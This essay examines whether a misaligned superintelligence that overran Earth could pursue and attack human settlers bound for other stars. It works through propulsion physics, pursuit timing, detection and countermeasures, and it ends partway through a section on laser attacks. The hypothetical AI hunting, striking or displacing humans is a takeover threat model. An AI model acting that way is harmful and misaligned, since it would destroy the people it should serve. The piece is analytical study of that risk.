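# Defending Interstellar Settlements Against Hostile or Misaligned Machines

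## What is the danger, and what must a reader know about travel between stars?

Interstellar settlement means founding permanent human communities around stars other than the Sun. Nobody has tried it. One of the older arguments for it is insurance, since people living elsewhere would survive if a war, an asteroid or a new disease killed everyone on Earth. Some supporters include artificial intelligence among these catastrophes. But moving away may protect people less well from AI than from an asteroid, because a machine that can plan and build might be able to follow them.

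A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers or other people did not intend and would reject. Developers can create such a system by accident. They train it until its behaviour looks right, but it may still have learned to pursue something they did not want in situations they never checked. A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, including science, engineering and strategy. Misalignment and capability are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. Settlers at another star would have to fear a system that was both misaligned and capable enough to build starships.

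### The objection that AI would follow

The best-known version of this worry comes from a conversation in 2012, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited Elon Musk at the rocket factory of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk said he wanted a colony on Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. According to Gizmodo's summary of a New York Times account, Hassabis answered that the plan would work provided superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk had not thought of this and had no reply. Soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind.

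Other accounts differ. In a 2017 Vanity Fair article, whose opening Taylor reprinted in *Elon Musk Takes On AI*, Musk himself brings up AI as a reason to want a "bolt-hole" on Mars, and Hassabis, amused, replies that AI would simply follow. The article adds that Musk thinks AI would not follow in some scenarios. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, quotes Hassabis directly about the visit. In his account, Hassabis adds AI to Musk's list of dangers, and Musk sits silent for almost a minute and then invests $5 million. Nobody in this account mentions machines following people to Mars.

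Peter Thiel, an investor who backed DeepMind alongside Musk, gave the exchange a much larger role in a New York Times interview in June 2025. According to UnHerd (2025), Thiel said Hassabis told Musk that "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", after which "Elon went quiet". Thiel said that in 2024 Musk stopped believing in Mars as a place to build a different society, because the US government and its AI would follow, and concluded that there was "nowhere to go".

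The objection does not depend on the anecdote, which is second-hand, as is Thiel's account of its effect. Nolan, in *DeepMind's boss joins Bill Gates, Werner Herzog, and many others*, asked Musk and Hassabis to comment on the New York Times version, and neither immediately responded. Musk's own statements do not show that he has given up on Mars as insurance. UnHerd points out that a month before Thiel's interview, Musk was still telling Fox News that colonizing the planet was essential to civilization's long-term survival. In 2023, with AI much on his mind, he told Isaacson that getting there was "now far more pressing".

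In October 2005 the Lifeboat Foundation invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to join its scientific advisory board. The foundation wanted to build a "space ark" in case out-of-control nanorobots (microscopic machines that copy themselves) destroyed all life on Earth. Aaronson published his refusal in a post, *Missing the boat* (Aaronson, 2005). He thought the risk was small and doubted that anyone could say which precautions would help against such unlikely events. He thought an ark might even make things worse. In the comments under the post, he also doubted that anyone could build a working ark, citing the failure of Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona.

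A reader then wrote that it was "silly to hope to escape the robots" by spaceship, since robots would easily chase the ships down if they wanted to, or persuade people not to leave. Another had already joked about Aaronson joining the ark as a secret agent of the nanorobots. Commenters in one blog thread had therefore raised pursuit, persuasion and infiltration twenty years ago, but only as assertions, and nobody there quantified the chase.

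Distance would presumably not protect a settlement on Mars from a machine capable of overrunning Earth. Mars is never much more than 400 million km from Earth, a radio signal gets there in 22 minutes at most, and space agencies have been sending machines there in under a year since the 1960s. The nearest star is about 100,000 times as far away as Mars at its most distant, so the claim that a hostile machine could easily reach it needs to be checked against the speed, fuel and time required.

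### Distance, speed and fuel

Light travels about 300,000 km per second, a speed physicists write as c. A light-year is the distance light covers in a year, about 9.5 trillion km. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light-years away, and the two brighter stars in the same system, Alpha Centauri, are slightly further. The next nearest, Barnard's Star, is about six light-years away.

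Journey time is distance divided by speed, so a trip of 4.24 light-years takes 424 years at one hundredth of the speed of light (0.01c) and about 21 years at one fifth (0.2c). Speeding up and slowing down add little to a slow ship's journey, because a ship accelerating at a tenth of Earth's gravity reaches 0.01c in about five weeks. Relativity also has little effect, since a clock on board loses only about 2 per cent at 0.2c.

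Present rockets are nowhere near such speeds. *Fermi Explorer team plans 80,000-year trip to Alpha Centauri* (Boyle, 2026) describes a Seattle-area nonprofit that hopes to raise $15 million and launch a probe towards Alpha Centauri by the end of 2029. The trip would take 80,000 years, which implies an average speed of about 16 km per second, or 0.00005c.

The reason is the rocket equation, which fits on one line:

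Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the total change in speed that the rocket can achieve, vₑ is the speed at which exhaust leaves the engine, m₀ is the rocket's mass with its fuel and m₁ is its mass once the fuel has gone. A rocket has to push its unburnt fuel along with it, so each increase in speed equal to vₑ multiplies the starting mass by about 2.7. The exhaust of a good chemical engine leaves at about 4.5 km per second. To reach 0.01c, which is 3,000 km per second, a rocket with such an engine would need a starting mass larger than its final mass by a factor with 290 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

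Space contains almost nothing to slow a ship down, so a ship that has accelerated to 3,000 km per second must use its engine to lose all of that speed. Stopping more than doubles the fuel needed, because the ship must carry its braking fuel throughout the first burn. The ratio of starting mass to final mass for a trip with a stop is the square of the ratio for a flyby.

The table shows the effect for a fusion engine with an exhaust speed of 10,000 km per second, roughly what the British Interplanetary Society assumed in the 1970s for Project Daedalus, its uncrewed probe design. Masses are given in tonnes at departure for each tonne of ship left at the end, which includes its engines and empty tanks.

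| Cruising speed | Years to Proxima Centauri | Departure mass, flying past | Departure mass, stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 424 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 0.05c | 85 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 0.1c | 42 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.2c | 21 | 400 | 163,000 |

With a given engine and fuel load, a craft that has to stop at its destination can cruise only half as fast as one that does not. For example, if a ship with a mass of twenty tonnes at departure and one tonne without fuel can fly past a star at 0.1c, it can instead cruise at 0.05c and stop there. A pursuer must also brake to rendezvous with its target, which means matching the target's speed and position, but not to strike it or fly past it. Engineers have proposed ways to brake without fuel, such as dragging a large magnetic field through the thin gas between the stars, but nobody has flown an interstellar craft that could try one.

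### Generation ships and light sails

A generation ship is a crewed ship so slow that only its passengers' descendants arrive. The most recent designs come from Project Hyperion, a competition run by the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a research charity. According to *Design Competition Results 2025* (2025), the competition asked for a ship that could keep 1,000 people, give or take 500, alive and in good order through a 250-year voyage. The third-place entry, Systema Stellare Proximum, puts a rotating ring inside a hollowed asteroid, which shields it from radiation. The runner-up, WFP Extreme, drew praise mostly for its treatment of culture and social life.

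The 250-year travel time was a condition of the contest and was not based on an engine design. Davies (2025) explains in *Project Hyperion Competition Results* that the competition concentrated on the ship and its inhabitants and left propulsion aside. To reach Proxima Centauri in 250 years, a ship would have to average 0.017c. The winning entry, Chrysalis, is a cylinder 58 km long with fusion engines. Its designers plan for it to accelerate at a tenth of Earth's gravity to only 0.01c and enter orbit around the planet Proxima b after about 400 years.

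Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025), an article on a website about interstellar flight, cautions against taking even that figure seriously, since the designers had no practical engine to work from and could just as easily have written 4,000 or 40,000 years. It considers life support as big a problem as propulsion. Soviet experimenters kept a crew alive in a fully closed system for 180 days, and a Chinese team seems to have managed about a year. Under the contest rules, an earlier ship or microbes sent ahead prepare the destination planet for settlement, and Centauri Dreams suggests that this earlier ship might be robotic.

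A light sail avoids the rocket equation because the laser that drives it stays at home. Light exerts a slight pressure on whatever it strikes, so a strong enough laser can push a thin mirror through space. The best-known plan of this kind is Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes the design. A rocket would carry the craft, which weighs about as much as a paperclip, some 60,000 km from Earth. An array of lasers on the ground would then shine 100 gigawatts onto a one-gram sail four metres wide, and ten minutes later the craft would be moving at 0.2c. It would pass Proxima Centauri after about two decades, send back what data it could and keep going, because it would have no laser at the far end to stop it.

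A 100-gigawatt beam bouncing off a perfect mirror pushes with about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. That force would accelerate a craft of only two grams at about 34,000 times Earth's gravity, close to the 40,000 that Scientific American says the sail must survive.

Starshot has stopped, at least for now, well short of hardware, and people involved in it disagree about how to describe its status. Its director, Pete Worden, told the magazine that he and his colleagues had "put the program on hold" and were trying to pass parts of it to others. The physicist Philip Lubin, whose work inspired the design, said that the $100 million Milner had pledged never came and that his own group received less than $200,000 over eight years. James Benford, who led the sail team, rejects claims that the project is dead. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, Benford (2026) argues that its leaders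 paused it in 2024 to restructure it and never cancelled it. He estimates that the first phase cost about $25 million, and says it did its job by looking for a fatal flaw in the idea and finding none. But he grants that the solutions are still only concepts and need experiments to verify them.

Work on the parts continues elsewhere. Greenwood (2026), in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, describes a reflective sheet 200 nanometres thick and 60 millimetres square. The sail Starshot wanted was nearly seventy times wider. The lasers are further from ready. Scientific American reports a price of about $100 per watt, which would put 100 gigawatts at $10 trillion. One of Starshot's early members thought the price had to fall by a factor of at least 2,000.

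Nobody has built a generation ship or an interstellar light sail. Every speed above 0.0001c in this comparison comes from a design study.

### Why machines can travel faster

Mass is the main reason. A crew needs air, water, farmland, shielding, rotation to simulate gravity, and enough companions to have children with. Suppose a ship carrying all this for a thousand people had a mass of 100,000 tonnes, about that of a large aircraft carrier. At 0.01c, its kinetic energy would be about three quarters of the energy the world uses in a year, and it would have to shed all that energy to stop at its destination. The two-gram sail at 0.2c has about as much kinetic energy as a hundred American households use in electricity in a year. Starshot's laser would take some 14,000 years to push the crewed ship to 0.01c, even if the beam could stay on target.

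The first reader to comment on the Centauri Dreams article argued that a large disk drive can already hold a leading AI model and that a ship crewed by AI needs no biosphere. Such a ship might therefore be small enough for a beam to launch it and for its own engine to brake it. He thought a robotic ship would almost certainly go first and stay ahead of any generation ship.

Human bodies also limit acceleration. People can live indefinitely at about one gravity and endure several for minutes, while armies already fire guided shells whose electronics survive more than 10,000 gravities. This limit matters less than it seems to for slow ships, which can reach 0.01c in five weeks, but it matters a great deal for a beam-driven craft, which must reach full speed before it leaves the laser's range.

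A machine can also switch most of itself off for four centuries if its parts last or it can repair them, and unlike a human crew, it needs no schools or reason to keep going. A probe at Proxima Centauri would wait eight and a half years for an answer from home, so it must be autonomous, able to navigate and make decisions without instructions. According to a Centauri Dreams article on a paper by the engineer Andreas Hein and the novelist Stephen Baxter, early interstellar missions will probably be uncrewed and rely on AI for this reason. The article also discusses self-replicating probes, which would build copies of themselves from material they found on arrival and send the copies on to other stars.

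Machines need not travel at 0.2c, or people at 0.01c. Crews could also use sails. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) mentions worked examples by the engineer Kevin Parkin of people travelling in future centuries on sailcraft more than 100 metres across. A paperclip-sized probe that cannot stop is also a poor model for a machine that has to land, mine and build. Such a machine must carry brakes and tools, and each extra tonne means more fuel or less speed, as it would for a crewed ship. Its minimum mass depends on how little equipment it needs to start an industry, and nobody has yet built a machine that can reproduce itself from raw rock.

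## Could a faster machine catch a slow crewed ship?

A machine that travels faster than a crewed ship can leave long after it and still get ahead. Call the ship's speed u, the pursuer's speed v and the ship's head start T. When the pursuer sets out, the ship is already a distance uT ahead, and from then on the gap shrinks at a rate of v − u. The pursuer draws level after a further

t = uT / (v − u)

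A pursuer may not care about the ship at all and may only want to reach the ship's destination first. If the star is a distance D away, the ship arrives D/u after its own departure, and the pursuer needs D/v for the same trip. The pursuer wins if it leaves within

D/u − D/v

of the ship. Both formulas leave out the time that each craft spends speeding up and slowing down. They hold even near the speed of light, provided someone at home measures all the speeds and times.

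The trip to Proxima Centauri takes 424 years at 0.01c and 21 at 0.2c, so a 0.2c pursuer can leave up to about 403 years after a 0.01c ship and still arrive first. If the ship left in 2100, it would arrive in 2524, and a machine that left in 2500 would arrive nearly three years earlier. The pursuer could also catch the ship on the way. If it left 100 years after the ship, when the ship was one light-year out, it would catch up in a little over five years, 1.05 light-years from the Sun.

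A ship at 0.1c does much better. It reaches Proxima in 42 years, and a 0.2c pursuer has to leave within about 21 years of the ship's departure to arrive first. If the pursuer leaves ten years after the ship, it needs another ten to catch up, and by then both are two light-years from home.

The table gives the longest delay, in years, that still lets a pursuer reach Proxima before the ship.

| Ship's speed | Pursuer at 0.05c | Pursuer at 0.1c | Pursuer at 0.2c | Pursuer at 0.99c |
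|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 339 | 382 | 403 | 420 |
| 0.05c | cannot win | 42 | 64 | 81 |
| 0.1c | cannot win | cannot win | 21 | 38 |

Against the slowest ship, a pursuer gains little from extreme speed. Going at 0.99c instead of 0.2c gives it only 17 more years on top of 403 and takes vastly more energy. A reader commenting on *Relativistic Colonization*, an online essay about races between spacecraft, similarly argued that raising a craft's speed from 0.99c to 0.999c saves very little time, whereas going from 0.1c to 0.2c makes sense. The crewed ship's own speed matters far more, and raising it is difficult with a crew aboard. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) estimates that protecting a crew from cosmic rays would take shielding equivalent to three feet of concrete around the whole ship, and adds that a fast ship risks disaster when it hits interstellar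 dust. Some designs are slower than 0.01c, including world ships, which *World ships* (2020) describes as large, self-sufficient vessels that move at a fraction of one per cent of the speed of light and take millennia to arrive.

Choosing a more distant star makes matters worse, because the head start a faster pursuer can overcome grows in proportion to the distance. Tau Ceti is 11.9 light-years away. A ship at 0.01c would take 1,190 years to get there, and a machine at 0.2c could leave 1,130 years after it and still arrive first.

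### The wait calculation

Writers on spaceflight have long known that a faster ship can overtake one that left earlier, though they worried about travellers being beaten to their destination rather than chased. In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later in faster ships have already settled it. *Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) called this prospect an incentive trap, because voyagers who expect faster ships to overtake them have a reason to delay leaving, and they could delay forever.

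Kennedy found a way out. Suppose the fastest available ship today would take τ₀ years and that speeds double every h years. Someone who waits t years before leaving arrives after a total of

t + τ₀ × 2^(−t/h)

years. Early on, each year of waiting takes more than a year off the trip. Later it takes off less, because the trip has become short. The total is smallest when one more year of waiting saves exactly one year of travel, which happens once the travel time has fallen to about 1.44h. A ship that leaves at that moment beats every ship that leaves before or after it.

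Kennedy's example was a trip of six light-years to Barnard's Star. According to Centauri Dreams, the journey would take 12,000 years at 150 km per second, but if speeds doubled every century, voyagers could wait 690 years and then make it in 100. Kennedy, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), puts the best departure slightly earlier, about 635 years from now, with a trip of 145 years, if growth continues at about 1.4 per cent a year. These figures fit speed doubling every century if the 1.4 per cent refers to energy, which rises as the square of speed.

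The astrophysicist René Heller thought speeds had grown much faster than that. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017), he compared a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre per second, with the Voyager 1 probe, at 17 km per second, and calculated growth of 4.72 per cent a year, or a doubling every 15 years. Because speed cannot keep doubling as it approaches the speed of light, he modelled growth in kinetic energy instead. At his rate, nobody gains by waiting once a trip takes less than about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, that means travelling at 19.6 per cent of the speed of light, almost exactly what Breakthrough Starshot aimed for.

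Heller does not claim that the growth will continue, and it may already have stopped. Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) pointed out that his curve mixes crewed vehicles with probes and plots Voyager's speed at 2015, although Voyager launched in the 1970s. They also noted that spacecraft leaving Earth have hardly become faster since then. One reader added that a probe must brake to do much at its destination, and that the calculation leaves this out.

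The wait calculation and the pursuit formula are the same inequality. A later ship overtakes an earlier one whenever its delay is shorter than the travel time it saves, D/u − D/v. At Heller's growth rate, a ship that left for Proxima one year after the 0.01c ship would go 4.72 per cent faster and arrive 18 years before it. Counting from the first ship's departure, the best-timed follower would leave after about 64 years and arrive after 86, more than three centuries before it. In a comment on Centauri Dreams, Kennedy wrote that the calculation might be crucial when rival groups race to colonize the same world, because a group that left at the wrong time would come last. *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy, 2013) treats the departure date as a significant risk for colonists.

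People fleeing an AI have a harder time avoiding being overtaken. Kennedy argued that a sudden leap in travel technology is unlikely, because overall growth is the sum of many sectors and no single discovery shifts it far. A superintelligence would be an exception if it sped up all the sectors at once. Kennedy also argued that leaving early can be the better choice if growth slows. Many of the disasters that settlers want insurance against would slow growth. A nuclear war or a plague would probably stop anyone at home from building faster ships, so a slow ship that had already left would not be overtaken. But an AI that destroyed or displaced the people on Earth might keep the shipyards running and improve them.

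### How soon could fast machines set out?

How much a head start of 20 or 400 years matters depends on how long a hostile machine would need to build its launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) provide an estimate in *Eternity in six hours*, although they were writing about aliens. To show how easily an advanced civilization could cross between galaxies, they worked out how humans might send a self-replicating probe to every galaxy within reach. They assumed artificial intelligence, self-copying machines, and full automation of any task that people can already do.

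Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where other machines make it into mirrors and generators. These beam more power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, half of the planet is suitable, and each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four, and end up with a swarm of collectors that catches nearly all the Sun's light.

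Electromagnetic guns or lasers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, which would carry only the fuel they needed to brake. The probes would travel at 0.5c, 0.8c or 0.99c, depending on whether they braked with nuclear fission, fusion or antimatter. If each probe carried a 30-gram replicator, the swarm could power launches to every reachable galaxy in half an hour to six hours. With a 500-tonne replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg take as an upper limit from a conservative 1980 design, the launches would take about 900 to 11,000 years.

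Those totals cover at least hundreds of millions of probes, but chasing one ship would take only a handful. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a 30-gram replicator that brakes from 0.5c with a fission rocket has a launch mass of 35 tonnes and a kinetic energy close to what humanity uses in a year. The 500-tonne replicator would need about 500 million tonnes of fission rocket to stop from the same speed, many times all the uranium that geologists think miners could recover on Earth. But a pursuer does not need to go that fast. At 0.2c, with the fusion exhaust speed of 0.084c that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the same machine would weigh about 5,500 tonnes at launch, and the swarm could supply the energy in well under a thousandth of a second.

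These are calculations of what physics permits, as Armstrong and Sandberg say. They concede that their fission rocket may be the weakest part of the design, because any loss of efficiency sharply reduces its ability to brake. A 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build an industry is much further than the rocket from anything that exists. Their best evidence that such a machine is possible is that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak.

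Even so, the 31 years are short compared with most of the margins above. A machine that began work on Mercury on the day a 0.01c ship left would finish its swarm centuries before it had to launch a pursuer. To catch a 0.1c ship, a 0.2c pursuer would have to leave within 21 years, before the swarm was finished. A 0.5c probe would reach Proxima in eight and a half years, so it could launch after 31 years and still arrive almost three years before the ship. It could probably leave sooner. On the same assumptions about growth, a rough calculation suggests there would be enough power to launch one 35-tonne probe about halfway through construction, if the launcher were ready by then. To arrive first, a 0.1c ship would have to leave some years before construction began, and a 0.01c ship would have to leave centuries before.

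### Overtaking, striking and boarding

Being faster than the ship lets a pursuer do three quite different things, and each has its own price.

The simplest option is for the machine to overtake the ship and hold the star before the settlers arrive, which doesn't require finding them on the way. The machine has to brake at the end of its journey, but travelling more slowly reduces the fuel it needs to do so. A machine that left for Proxima at the same time as a 0.01c ship and travelled at only 0.02c would arrive 212 years ahead. With an exhaust speed of 0.03c, close to the figure for Project Daedalus, it would weigh about two tonnes at the start of braking for every tonne that arrived.

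A pursuer could strike the ship without braking, but aiming would be difficult. A faster impact does more damage, and at a closing speed of 0.19c each kilogram of the pursuer would release roughly as much energy as 400,000 tonnes of TNT.

Boarding, or taking over the ship without destroying it, requires a rendezvous. A pursuer that comes up at 0.2c behind a 0.01c ship has to slow by 0.19c. With an exhaust speed of 0.03c, the rocket equation gives a mass ratio of about 560, and relativity raises it to nearly 620. Armstrong and Sandberg's better fusion engine would lower it to about 10. A pursuer with the worse engine can get nearly as low a ratio by approaching more slowly. The next table shows the results for a ship with a 100-year head start, ignoring braking time and assuming that a launcher at home accelerates the pursuer.

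| Pursuer's speed | Years to draw level | Distance from the Sun, in light-years | Tonnes before braking per tonne after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02c | 100 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.05c | 25 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| 0.1c | 11 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 0.2c | 5 | 1.05 | 560 |

A machine at 0.05c would reach the ship in 25 years using little fuel, and the ship would still have three centuries to go. One reader of Centauri Dreams expected that fast ships from home would meet slow world ships on the way and that nobody on board need be out of touch, but a hostile machine could intercept a ship in the same way.

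Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, doubts that one probe could easily chase down another between the stars, and assumes that they could meet only inside planetary systems. He was answering a suggestion that some self-replicating probes might mutate and prey on the others. He points out that predators on Earth catch prey that rests, eats and does not always run at full speed. Probes spreading outwards as fast as the technology allows would not give predators that chance, because the predators could go no faster and would also have to stop to replicate.

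Wiley's argument depends on predator and prey having the same top speed, so it doesn't apply to a crewed ship at 0.01c. His second consideration may help settlers more. A predator can get ahead in only one direction at a time, while its prey scatters in all directions, so catching a hundred ships bound for a hundred stars would take a hundred pursuers. Whether that deters an attacker depends on the resources each pursuer requires, which would be small for a machine with Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm.

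### Finding the ship

The ship's departure would be impossible to miss from Earth. Suppose the ship weighs 100,000 tonnes and accelerates at a tenth of Earth's gravity with an exhaust speed of 0.03c. Its engine must put about 440 terawatts into the exhaust, more than twenty times the rate at which humanity uses energy. The burn lasts five weeks, and when it ends the ship is only about as far away as Neptune.

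People who search for alien spacecraft have worked out what such engines would look like. Fusion pulses might give off flashes of hard X-rays, while a fusion-powered ion engine would glow mainly in ultraviolet or visible light, according to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022). The engineer Robert Zubrin made the standard estimates of detection range in 1995. According to *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022), observers could see the light of a large drive from up to hundreds of light-years away. They could pick up low-frequency radio from a magnetic sail, which a ship might use as a brake, from thousands of light-years away. These ranges apply to very powerful ships, and *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) lists Zubrin's visible case at 120,000 terawatts. The same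 paper mentions an older classification that puts slow world ships in a separate class labelled "innocuous".

Once the engine stops, the ship becomes much harder to see. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) notes that a craft might be visible only while it speeds up, slows down or turns, and that distance severely limits radar. *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada, 2012) suggests looking for light that a fast ship reflects, whatever its engine, but there is very little light to reflect between the stars.

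Heat is harder to hide, because a crewed ship has to get rid of it. If a thousand people and their farms give off 100 megawatts at room temperature, a telescope as sensitive as the James Webb Space Telescope could detect the ship from about 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). A light-year is 63,000 units, and detecting the ship from that far away would take a mirror several kilometres across. A civilization that has taken Mercury apart could build one, but it would be far too large for a small pursuer to carry. The passengers also know which direction a pursuer would come from, so they could put a cold screen behind the ship and let the heat escape forwards.

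The pursuer's best clue is the route. Vidal and colleagues suggest searching star catalogues for fast objects whose paths begin at one star and end at another, because such paths would almost never occur naturally. A hostile machine at home doesn't need to search, because it saw the ship leave and knows its speed, its direction and almost certainly its destination. If the ship coasts, the machine can calculate its position a century later from its speed and direction.

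A small burn can make a blind shot at the ship's predicted track miss. If the crew changes the ship's sideways speed by 10 metres per second, which takes some 110 kg of fuel with the fusion engine, the ship will be 0.2 astronomical units (30 million km) off that track after a hundred years. An attacker could try to fill the whole region with debris instead, but sending a one-gram grain through every 10,000 square metres of a disc with a radius of 0.2 astronomical units would take around 300 billion tonnes of grains.

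The attacker therefore has to send a machine that can look for the ship and steer. Suppose it closes at 0.19c and first sees the ship from one astronomical unit away, which leaves it 44 minutes. If it is on course to miss by 1,000 km, it can correct the error with a sideways speed of about 380 metres per second, which is easy even for a small chemical rocket. But if the ship has drifted 0.2 astronomical units from its expected track, the pursuer would have to move sideways at 12,000 km per second. With a more realistic sideways speed of 10 km per second, it would need to spot the ship more than a month ahead, from about 1,200 astronomical units away. That is over twenty times the range of the Webb-like telescope.

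Help from home would close much of this gap for the attacker. Suppose it has built the giant mirror there and can track a ship one light-year away. Light from the ship takes a year to reach the mirror, and the mirror's report takes about another year to reach the pursuer, so the pursuer's information is about two years old. In two years, the same 10-metre-per-second burn moves the ship only about 630,000 km. A pursuer with 10 km per second to spare could correct for that from 24 astronomical units away, which is within range of the smaller telescope. The crew's ability to hide therefore depends on whether anyone at home has built very large telescopes, which a hostile superintelligence would presumably do.

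### What the crew could do about it

The defence that uses the least propellant is for the crew to make small burns at random intervals and tell nobody, so that the attacker cannot predict them. The burns have to be faint enough to go undetected, which favours a weak thruster over the main engine. They also have to cancel out eventually, since the ship must still reach its star, and the closer it gets, the less it can stray from its course.

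Crews could also watch for the launch, because its light would reach the ship well before a pursuer travelling at 0.2c. If the ship has a head start of 100 years, the flash arrives about a year after the launch and the pursuer more than four years after that, which leaves time for further burns. A pursuer at 0.99c would give the crew less than four days of warning, but it would have even less time to aim, because it would close the last astronomical unit in only eight and a half minutes.

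If the crew missed the launch, they would have to detect the pursuer itself. *SETI in 2020* (Wright, 2021) mentions a study by Hoang and Loeb, which concluded that the Webb telescope could detect objects moving through the Solar System at a moderate fraction of the speed of light. Detection would probably be harder in the dark between the stars. A boarding craft would be easier to spot than a projectile because it has to fire its engine toward the ship to brake. Slowing from 0.2c at a tenth of Earth's gravity takes almost two years.

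The ship loses its advantage once the pursuer has found it, and dodging at the last moment will probably not work. In the final 44 minutes, a ship accelerating at a tenth of Earth's gravity could shift its position by about 3,400 km. A pursuer that could still see it would only have to accelerate equally hard, and machines can tolerate far higher acceleration.

The crew might then try to destroy the pursuer, whose speed makes it vulnerable to collisions. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe tough enough to survive an exploding grenade, or about 800 kilojoules. At 0.19c, a one-microgram grain of dust would hit with twice that energy. Spreading one such grain over every square centimetre of a disc 10 km in radius behind the ship would take about three tonnes of dust. The crew would have to know the pursuer's line of approach and place the cloud a long way back, or the wreckage would hit the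 ship. An attacker could respond by sending more pursuers or by flying a disposable shield ahead of the pursuer, a measure Armstrong and Sandberg mention as protection against natural dust.

The crew's remaining option is to outrun the machine. Burning all their braking fuel would roughly double their speed, to 0.02c, but then they could not stop. *Relativistic Colonization* describes hypothetical societies that gather material in flight and improve their engines on the way, so they stay ahead of anything launched later. As a reader objected, a moving ship has to accelerate whatever it gathers to its own speed, which takes a great deal of energy. This takes less energy at 0.01c than at the near-light speeds in the essay, but there is also very little to gather between the stars. The crew would also have to invent faster ships in a closed habitat, while a machine at home could use the resources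 of a whole planetary system.

These measures might well save a ship from a projectile, but they do not protect against a machine that overtakes the ship and reaches the destination first.

### Is there a distance at which pursuit becomes impossible?

In principle, there is a limit to how far a machine could pursue a ship. According to the standard theory, the expansion of space is speeding up, and very distant galaxies will eventually recede so fast that nothing sent from here can reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region that people could still influence the affectable universe, and calculates that it extends 16.5 billion light-years in every direction. Slower craft have proportionally less reach, so a machine holding a constant 0.2c could reach no farther than 3.3 billion light-years.

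This boundary shrinks by about one light-year a year relative to the galaxies, so a fugitive could get beyond the reach of any pursuer, but only with an enormous head start. A ship that could keep up 0.99c indefinitely could eventually reach galaxies that are now 16.3 billion light-years away, though it would need repeated thrust because the expansion slows moving objects. A light-speed signal would fail to catch the ship only if it was sent at least about 165 million years after the ship left.

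According to Ord, each group of galaxies will be permanently cut off from all the others after about 150 billion years, so a disaster in one can no longer spread to the rest. Until then, war and bad ideas can still spread between groups.

Even this depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, and cosmologists are now arguing about it. If dark energy stays constant, as the standard theory assumes, the result is "unbridgeable gulfs" (Quanta Magazine, *Is Dark Energy Getting Weaker?*, 2025). If it changes over time, other futures are possible. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, November 2026) reported that a survey of millions of galaxies points to a universe that behaves differently from what current theories predict, with a remote possibility that it will one day collapse. The final results of a separate 20-year survey do not quite fit the leading theory either (Quanta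 Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). However, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) described astronomers' relief in June at evidence that the acceleration continues. Ord allows for somewhat weaker dark energy, which would still leave most galaxies out of reach for ever, but his limits might not apply if the acceleration ended altogether.

The expansion of the universe is not carrying away Proxima Centauri or any other star that a generation ship might plausibly aim for, because gravity holds the Milky Way together. Gravity also binds the Milky Way to its neighbours in the Local Group, a cluster of some 55 galaxies. A ship travelling at 0.01c would take 250 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and a machine from the Solar System could still follow it there.

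## How could a settlement at another star be attacked, and how could each attack be stopped?

A machine that never catches the ship can still attack the settlement. In November 2025 Beren Millidge published an essay about war between two galaxies. He considers attacks by beams of light, fast projectiles and craft that land, and concludes that a prepared defender usually wins. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, about 600,000 times the distance to Proxima Centauri, and each side uses the energy of all its stars. Settlers at Proxima would be much closer to their attacker and probably much weaker, so the same calculations give different results for them. Space-Warfare-Analysis' anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, lists nine objections to the essay. Some matter at this shorter range, and some contain errors.

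Suppose the attacker is near the Sun and the settlers at Proxima live partly on a planet and partly in habitats, which are artificial structures in space that can change their orbits.

### Beams

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to reach the settlers is the attack itself. Its weakness is that every beam spreads. At a distance D, a beam of wavelength λ from a mirror or array of width a (its aperture) makes a spot of radius

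r = 1.22 × λ × D / a

In an example from *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026), a 10-metre telescope sends out an infrared beam with a wavelength of one micrometre. At 45 astronomical units, not far beyond Neptune, the formula gives a spot about 800 km in radius, though Bailer-Jones gives this figure as the diameter. The next table uses the same wavelength.

| Aperture | Spot radius at Proxima | Spot radius at Andromeda |
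|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 49,000 km | 29 billion km |
| 10 km | 4,900 km | 2.9 billion km |
| 1,000 km | 49 km | 29 million km |

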